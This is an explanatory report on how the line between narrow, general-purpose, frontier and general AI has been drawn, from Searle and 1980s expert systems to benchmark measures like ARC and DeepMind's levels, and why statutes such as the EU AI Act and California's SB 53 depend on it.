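# How the boundary between narrow and general AI has been redrawn, and why regulation depends on it

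## What narrow, general and frontier AI mean, and why a law needs the distinction

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does one task or a limited set of tasks, such as reading number plates or ranking loan applicants. General-purpose AI does many distinct tasks competently, and companies can build it into a wide range of products. Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose models, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Lawmakers care about these distinctions because they want to regulate some AI more strictly than the rest. By August 2026 the European Union and three US states had statutes for the most capable general-purpose models, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Each statute needs a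 test for which models it covers.

### Two ways to score a loan applicant

A bank in the EU may want to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. It can use a credit-scoring program, which a developer has built from records of past loans and which does nothing else. Or it can give the applicant's file to a chatbot model, which will also produce a score, but will write computer code or answer chemistry questions for anyone who asks.

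The EU's AI Act deals with the scoring program fairly simply, by listing credit scoring of individuals as a "high-risk" use. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a score for a consumer loan or a mortgage. It excludes one that only values the collateral or helps the applicant fill in the form. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, the authority that already supervises a bank's finances also judges its scoring system. That authority gets the documentation and the developer's training and testing data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code for its assessment and has exhausted the other evidence or found it insufficient. The high-risk duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),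 a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026.

Evidence of this sort suits a program with one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The evaluator holds back some of the data, here loans whose outcome the bank already knows, and counts how often the program predicts that outcome correctly. The task determines what to test, the range of inputs has known limits, and a second evaluator with the same data should get the same result. A supervisor can also count separately for different groups of applicants to see whether the program is more often wrong about one of them.

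With the chatbot, the answer depends on whether the authority is looking at the model (the trained network) or a system (a product built around it). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the model. It starts by demanding information, and a developer who supplies incomplete or misleading details faces fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the response does not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office is investigating systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models), it can test the model itself and could check the answers about chemistry. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets it bring in independent experts and ask for access to the source code or to an API, a connection through which other software can send requests to the model.

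But the financial supervisor is again responsible for the loan score if the bank builds its own scoring system on top of the model. A supervisor that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model may apply to the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide whatever it considers relevant. *Article 75* in the European Commission's text sets out this procedure. It also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of a product when one company makes both the model and the product, with exceptions that include systems a financial institution provides.

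Whether an ordinary chatbot counts as a credit-scoring system depends largely on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its instructions, terms of service and advertising present it as useful for more or less anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its purpose then includes those uses. A provider that promotes credit scoring in its sales material cannot avoid this classification by forbidding that use in the terms of service.

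A supervisor can learn nothing about a model's abilities in chemistry from a file of repaid loans, and the AI Office can learn little from a chemistry test about whether a bank in Lyon turns down the wrong loan applicants. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give this as the reason for asking whether models need legal duties of their own. Training fixes what a model can do, every system built on it inherits those abilities, and no single application reveals them all.

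Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. The uses of a general-purpose model have no common purpose, so a rule for the model can only target technical properties such as its size, which makes the rule broad in scope but shallow in substance. They also doubt the tests, since a model's results on standard question sets are often a weak guide to its performance at a real task. They would mostly regulate uses. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on which harm one has in mind. An unfair loan refusal depends on how the bank has set up its system, while help with a chemical weapon depends far more on what the model has learned. In the weapon case, waiting for the harmful use before acting is a poor plan.

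### Four different scales

Narrow, general-purpose, frontier and AGI sound like rungs on one ladder, but they belong to different scales.

The terms "narrow" and "general-purpose" describe the range of tasks a model can do. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts a definition of a general-purpose system as one that can handle many different tasks, including some its developers did not intend to train it for. It contrasts these with fixed-purpose systems for jobs such as image classification or voice recognition. The AI Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Neither text specifies how many tasks are enough, and it is hard to see how one could. US state laws use "foundation model" for nearly the same thing.

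"Frontier" describes how capable a model is relative to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the term to general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies it to models that outperform all those in wide use for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a model can stop being frontier without changing, because other models have overtaken it.

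The term "frontier AI" is used more loosely than these two definitions suggest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends it to leading models in specialised fields and does not require a fixed amount of computing power. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability and computing power, along with the view that the term is hype that distracts from existing harms. It concludes that there is no agreed definition. In this report, frontier models are general-purpose unless otherwise stated.

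Definitions of AGI all measure a system's skill against people's, but they differ over how many tasks count as "most" and what it takes to "match" a person. The best model in the world could fall short of AGI, and if several companies reached AGI, the slowest of them might no longer be at the frontier.

A general AI system can be much less skilled than a narrow one. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training for any of these tasks, but it did them badly. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player but can only play chess. Regulators have little reason to worry about either system, even though GPT-2 is much more general and Stockfish is superhuman at chess.

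Danger therefore has to be measured separately, and lawmakers use the word "risk" in at least two senses. The credit-scoring program is "high-risk" under the AI Act because a wrong score can keep someone from getting a mortgage, though the program may be quite simple. In the frontier statutes, catastrophic risk means mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, while discrimination and surveillance are covered by other laws that regulate how people use a system. A narrow model might also pose a catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* excludes such models from its definition of the frontier but says they may still deserve an audit.

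### How training makes a model narrow or general

A model is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by repeated correction. The computer runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the right answer, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. It then repeats the process with the next example.

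For the credit-scoring program, each example is a past borrower's file, labeled to show whether the borrower repaid. Engineers call training on labeled examples supervised learning. Somebody has to supply the labels, and the finished program can predict only what the labels record, so a new task usually requires a new model.

A chatbot model begins with a much longer stage, called pre-training, on data that nobody has labelled. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, and the computer turns it into exercises by hiding a word or cutting a passage short. The model has to guess what is missing. Because the right answer is already in the text, the technique is called self-supervised learning. It can use billions or trillions of pieces of data, where a task-specific system might use thousands or millions.

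Training a model to guess words can produce one that writes software, because guessing well across enough varied text draws on many skills. Some chemistry helps with a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol, some idea of what a program is helps with its next line, and a sense of who gets refused helps with a bank's letter to someone who has missed four payments. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an internal representation of text that the model can use for tasks it never trained for, but they leave open whether that representation amounts to "meaning". Developers don't list the skills beforehand, and they find out much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

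The method does not guarantee breadth, since a model trained only on protein sequences will mostly learn about proteins. Specialising a broad model later does not remove its breadth. Developers normally follow pre-training with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to follow instructions or to do one job better. The bank could fine-tune a chatbot model into a loan scorer without knowing how the chatbot's makers built it. Wang and colleagues would still call the result general-purpose, because it uses the same internal representation.

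A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers use the similar term FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed. The best-known legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed a million billion operations every second would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at the same time.

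### The legal vocabulary

The scope of a law is the set of people and things it binds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as the standard way to determine which entities must comply with which obligations. A threshold spares some companies the burden of complying and lets the regulator concentrate on the others. It is also crude, because most risks rise gradually but the obligations take effect all at once when a company crosses the threshold.

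Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislature has set the limit in advance, and a camera can detect violations. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because somebody has to judge afterwards what was reasonable. In AI law, "more than 10²⁶ operations" is a rule and "significant generality" is a standard. Rules let companies plan ahead, while standards adapt better to cases that nobody foresaw.

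Speed is also a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for danger on the road. A speed limit can be over-inclusive, catching a careful driver on an empty motorway, or under-inclusive, missing a drunk one doing 60. For a threshold in training compute, Wang and colleagues give the examples of a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing power and a misinformation bot that needs very little. The climate example is an objection only to a law based on compute alone. The EU and California apply their thresholds to general-purpose or foundation models, which most climate models are not.

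A technology-neutral law governs an activity or its consequences, whatever the means. A ban on discrimination in lending binds the bank whether a clerk, a scoring program or a chatbot makes the decision. A technology-specific law governs a particular technique or kind of machine. Compliance is easier to check, and the law can apply before anyone has released or used the technology, which matters if the harm would be irreversible. But it gives people a reason to switch techniques. Wang and colleagues cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got commercially useful new traits. They concede that over- and under-inclusion are, strictly, faults of rules and not of technology-specific law as such. Technology-specific laws tend to have these faults because they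 so often contain a number.

### The tests a definition can use

A legal definition can sort AI by any of these tests:

- Intended use: the law looks at what the provider offers the system for, going by its instructions, advertising and technical documents.
- Description of generality: the law describes in words how broad a model's abilities must be, and a regulator or court decides whether a given model fits.
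- Training compute: the law sets a number of operations and covers models whose training took more.
- Tested capability: evaluators measure what a model can do, and duties apply above a certain level of ability.
- Developer size: the law looks at the company, usually at its revenue, and spares the smaller ones some or all of the duties.
- Official designation: a public body names particular models, as the European Commission may do under the AI Act on criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools.

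Legislatures usually combine several criteria. California's frontier law, SB 53, starts with a description of generality, adds a compute threshold, and reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. The AI Act also combines generality and compute, but exceeding its compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can try to rebut that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold.

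## How researchers separated specialised from general programs, 1980 to 2010

Researchers divided AI into kinds long before any legislature did. The best-known early division, by the philosopher John Searle, did not depend on how many tasks a program could perform.

### Weak and strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle accepted weak AI but argued against strong AI. Weak AI treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, because a psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to state it precisely and can then test it. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people think.

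John Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because Schank's team had given it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI took this as real understanding.

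Searle answered with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines himself in a room with a Chinese story, some questions about it and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rulebook tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would look like a native speaker's, yet he would have no idea that the story was about a hamburger. He is doing everything the computer does, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either. Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

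For both Schank's supporters and Searle, whether a program is strong AI doesn't depend on the range of its tasks. Schank's supporters' claims implied that a program that answered questions about restaurants was already strong AI. Searle meant his argument to cover any computer simulation of human thought, so it would rule out even a program that could do every job a person can do.

Later writers nevertheless used "strong AI" for broad, human-level ability. An EBSCO reference article lists it as another name for AGI, and *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses it for the machines that others call AGI. Using one term for both meanings is unhelpful to lawmakers because it suggests that capable machines can't be regulated until someone settles whether machines have minds. A model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is just as dangerous whether or not it understands anything in Searle's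 sense.

### Expert systems and brittleness

Engineers had a more practical worry about the programs of the day. AI's big success of the 1970s, according to Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to problems in one field. The knowledge takes the form of if-then rules, and a separate component, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of a case. Here are three invented rules, much too crude for a real patient:

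- If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, add "possible meningitis" to the facts.
- If the facts include "possible meningitis" and the laboratory has found bacteria in the spinal fluid, add "bacterial meningitis".
- If the facts include "bacterial meningitis" and the patient has no penicillin allergy, recommend penicillin.

Suppose a doctor enters a fever, a stiff neck, bacteria in the spinal fluid and no allergy. The engine looks for a rule whose conditions are all among the facts. At first only the rule for suspecting meningitis fits, so the engine adds that suspicion to the facts. The laboratory rule then fits too, and its result triggers the rule that recommends penicillin. If the doctor asks why, the program can print the rules it used.

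The engine contains no medical knowledge. With other rules, it could work out how to configure a computer. By the mid-1980s, customers could choose from many "shells", which were engines they filled with their own rules.

MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that in its intended use MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists, but he was more interested in what it lacked. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not death. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long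 before the course ended. If a doctor entered the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was complete, the program would reply "unrecognized response".

McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually give no sign of having reached its edge. The doctor can see that the Legionnaires' reply is a failure, but the cholera recommendation is more worrying because it looks just like a good one.

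Panton and colleagues repeat two more examples. One program approved a car loan for an applicant who gave his age as 18 and reported twenty years in the same job. Another program diagnosed skin diseases, and a user answered its usual questions about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet. The user reported reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnosed measles. Its rules about spots may have been sound, but no dermatologist had thought to include the fact that cars don't catch diseases.

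McCarthy wrote in *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) that until programs have some common sense, a person has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. Doctors disagreed about whether the user's judgment was enough for MYCIN, and the program never went into routine use. Brittle programs were at least easy to describe to outsiders, because nobody had to wonder what else a program like MYCIN might be able to do.

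### Four ideas of generality

McCarthy lectured on generality when he won the Turing Award in 1971, but he could not write the lecture up to his satisfaction. He tried again in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), where he called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". Adding a small new idea to a program often meant rewriting the whole program, and nobody could build a database of common-sense facts for any program to consult. He thought the main difficulty was finding a language to express those facts.

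A can of food is sterile if it is sealed and all the bacteria inside are dead. Rules like MYCIN's apply only to particular things, so a program using them would have to reason about killing each bacterium separately. To conclude that heating the sealed can kills them all, a program must be able to reason about every bacterium in the can without a list of them. A richer logic can express this, but its general statements need exceptions. Birds can fly, except for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and a critic can always think of another exception. McCarthy's best hope was a form of logic that lets a program conclude that a bird can fly unless the known facts point to something abnormal.

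In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) put more weight on the quantity of knowledge. They argued that people fall back on general knowledge and on analogies with unrelated subjects when their expertise runs out. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army and look for a way to contain it. A program could do the same only if it held a huge number of facts, so in 1984 Lenat's team in Austin, Texas, began entering them by hand, expecting to need at least a million. Many were too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as the fact that a president has to be alive.

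The Cyc project started from the belief that a program could not learn facts such as "Once people die, they stay dead" from text, because textbooks and manuals leave them out. Lenat (1995) recalled starting with "little chance of success" and hoping that by the mid-1990s Cyc would hold enough knowledge to gather more through language understanding and machine learning. In 2006, Cyc held millions of statements, but Panton and colleagues were still describing the work that remained, and people still had to write the common-sense knowledge themselves. Language models have since learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, so the project's founding belief now looks mistaken.

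John Holland thought programs should find their own rules. His *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) describes what he called classifier systems, in which many simple if-then rules respond at the same time to messages about the situation. Rules that lead to good results gain more influence. The program also combines parts of existing rules into new ones, much as breeding mixes the traits of two parents, and tries them out. In *Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull quotes Holland and his co-authors promising performance and learning without the brittleness of most expert systems. A general program, in this sense, can adapt to situations its designer did not foresee, though it presumably needs enough feedback to tell good rules from bad. McCarthy had seen an earlier scheme that made random changes to programs and kept the useful ones. It learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.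 He thought something closer to evolution might be worth trying, but he wasn't optimistic.

In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) located generality in a program's basic organisation. SOAR was meant to work on the full range of tasks, from routine to open-ended, use whatever methods they required, and learn about every aspect of them. It treats each task as a search. In a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles, every arrangement of the tiles is a "state", sliding a tile into the gap is an "operator", and the goal is one particular arrangement. If SOAR's rules do not determine which tile to move, it treats that choice as a smaller problem and searches for an answer in the same way. It then stores the result as a new rule for similar situations.

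The three researchers reported that SOAR had solved about a dozen classic puzzles, handled some syllogisms and parsed a little English. It had also reproduced about a quarter of the functions of R1, an expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. They also listed what was missing, including deliberate planning and any way for SOAR to take on a new task by itself. That second gap seems to me the most damaging, because a person first had to turn every task into states and operators, so SOAR's range depended a good deal on how much of this work its programmers did. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes later additions, such as a memory for past episodes.

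All four proposals treated generality as a property of a program's design, so anyone checking whether a program was general would have had to study that design. None set a number of tasks or a test score that would be enough, though SOAR's list was a step in that direction. McCarthy did say he might change his mind about logic if other people had "significant success in achieving generality" without it.

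### The words "AGI" and "narrow AI"

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war, contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology while at the University of Maryland. He coined the phrase, and *Wired* has since told his story under the headline "The Man Who Invented AGI".

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud defined advanced AGI mainly by the work it could take over. Such systems rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They need not work like a brain or be conscious, so the definition does not depend on the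 answer to Searle's question.

The definition suited his argument about arms races. People limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them everywhere would remove that limit. Two evenly matched rivals would then both be under pressure to start building weapons first, and perhaps to attack first. This argument applied however the machines worked inside, as long as they could do the jobs.

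The phrase then appeared again, apparently independently. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but used it for the book, and learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field.

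The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel disliked the pairing because "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning, and because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an insulting word for a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue. Searle used "strong" to describe whether a program has a mind, while "narrow" describes its range, so a program could in principle be both. "Narrow" is a sensible opposite for "general", and that pair remained in use.

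Goertzel, too, had doubts about the term "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others and so none is completely general. He later proposed a formal measure that separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is.

### The AI effect

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". Chess is the usual example. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs now count as narrow AI. One explanation is that sceptics keep changing the standard so they never have to give machines credit. Another is that early researchers guessed wrong about which tasks need general intelligence.

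McCarthy treated chess as a specialised skill in 1971, 26 years before a machine beat the world champion. This is some evidence that people did not downgrade chess because a machine had won. The 1971 draft of his Turing lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, gives chess and theorem proving as examples of "particular intellectual activities" and contrasts them with a general artificial intelligence that could tackle any problem a person can. He had noticed the underlying pattern by 1958, when he wrote *Programs with Common Sense*. People were already programming computers to solve problems that take high intelligence in humans, but no program could do some of the verbal reasoning that almost anyone finds easy.

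McCarthy cared more about common sense than most researchers did, so his view is weak evidence of what the others thought. A commenter on Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* says that McCarthy and his contemporaries all thought chess was "the key to everything". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1971 draft, although they may have hoped that work on chess would reveal principles they could use elsewhere.

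The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which McCarthy wrote with three colleagues, is better evidence of a moving standard. One of its aims, as quoted by Language Log, was to make machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". A problem leaves that category as soon as a machine solves it, so the standard moves because of how it is worded.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. What counted as "intelligence" in the Dartmouth sense shifted with each success, but McCarthy's 1971 standard for "general" did not have to shift, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Deep Blue showed that a program could play chess at champion level without being good at other things.

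However, once a machine has succeeded at a task, anyone can make the excuse that the task never needed general intelligence. The only real protection is to name in advance the tasks that do. A law that defined AI as software for tasks "requiring human intelligence" would have a similar weakness, because a company could argue that each newly automated task did not require human intelligence after all.

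### What policymakers inherited

By about 2010 the usual view was that all AI in use was narrow and general AI was hypothetical. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) called AI's ultimate goal "probably far off". IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) still called AGI "hypothetical" after an update in July 2026.

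In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn points out that national governments, the EU, the OECD and UNESCO had drawn up principles for narrow AI but had given little attention to AGI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also focused on particular uses of AI.

This accurately described the software in use in 2010. But "narrow" meant a system for one job or a few, and "general" had come to mean one that could match people at nearly everything. Neither word fitted a program that could do hundreds of different things, many of them badly. In 2020, a year after OpenAI released GPT-2, Bess expected a "gradual, messy series of innovations" to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI.

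## Attempts to define and score general intelligence

McCarthy, Lenat, Holland and the SOAR team looked for generality in a program's design. Later researchers tried to measure it by what a system achieves, and a regulator could collect that evidence without reading source code.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious measure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, and an environment is any task that responds with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are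 heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

Their formula adds up the agent's results across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that pay out a total reward of no more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
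- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The environments are weighted because E is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58.

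Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, and it carries little weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever has worked best. That program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The formula therefore gives a precise meaning to the idea that a weak system can be more general than a strong one.

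Nobody can calculate the score. To confirm a value of K, an evaluator would have to show that no shorter program describes the environment. Some of the shorter candidates run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do. More computing time can improve an estimate of K, but the evaluator never knows how much error is left. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is hard to build a practical test from the formula.

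Even a good approximation would cause trouble for a regulator, because K depends somewhat on the programming language the evaluator uses for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter consider this effect minor, since changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But ten extra bits reduce a weight about a thousandfold, so two evaluators could rank the same pair of models differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems right for a legal test, because the situations a regulator worries about are rarely the ones with the shortest descriptions.

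### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains on tasks it was not prepared for, relative to its starting knowledge and practice. He distinguishes this efficiency from skill itself, such as the ability to drive. A student who passes a driving test after ten lessons has learned more efficiently than one who needed a hundred, though both now have the same licence. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at a known task, so a high score on such a task is poor evidence of generality. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether it covers everything people mean by intelligence.

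Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure this kind of learning with tasks that are easy for people. In the first two versions, each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. For the second, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the second version. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same version, though commercial models run with much more computing power than the competition allows.

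The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. An AI system beats the test when it is at least as efficient as people, on average, across all the private games. The organisers set the human level by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

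When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on an adapted harness and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

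Both scores are genuine, but the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use them. Companies have a stake in which score counts. OpenAI had already published *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* about an earlier model. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the test. That rule is sensible, but a statute with a pass mark of 80% would have had to include it before September, when the same model passed on one harness and failed on the other.

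ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but on the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It had already said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may mostly measure aptitude for that class. A lawmaker could treat failure on the ARC tests as evidence that a model is not AGI, but could not treat success as evidence that it is.

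### A grid of levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind took a less mathematical approach. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and concluded that a good one should look at what a system can do, ignoring how it works inside and whether anyone has deployed it. It should also keep performance separate from generality. Their grid has a row for each level of performance and a column each for narrow and general systems, with these examples from 2023:

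| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
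| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared only with that of fluent writers. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but was rated level 1 overall because it was weaker at most other tasks.

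Morris and colleagues deliberately left a task list and a pass mark out of the grid, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and expected the eventual pass mark to be very high but below 100%. The models of late 2026 would surely rank higher than ChatGPT did in 2023. Whether they have reached "Competent AGI" or something above it depends on the choice of tasks, so two people could disagree about the same test results.

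The grid's two columns also make generality a yes-or-no matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that it comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they propose five levels:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks.
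3. It works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
4. It works across most domains of human cognitive work.
5. It can do every cognitive task that people can.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at level 1 for generality, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. Claude could use tools and carry out long sequences of actions, but they record those abilities on separate scales for autonomy, goal complexity and effect on the world. The Waymo car is less general than either chatbot but scores higher than both on autonomy and effect on the world, which is reasonable because it can injure people. The five levels describe generality better than a division into narrow and general does, but a regulator who looked only at generality would have treated the two chatbots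 alike and worried least about the car and AlphaGo.

### Ten domains and one total

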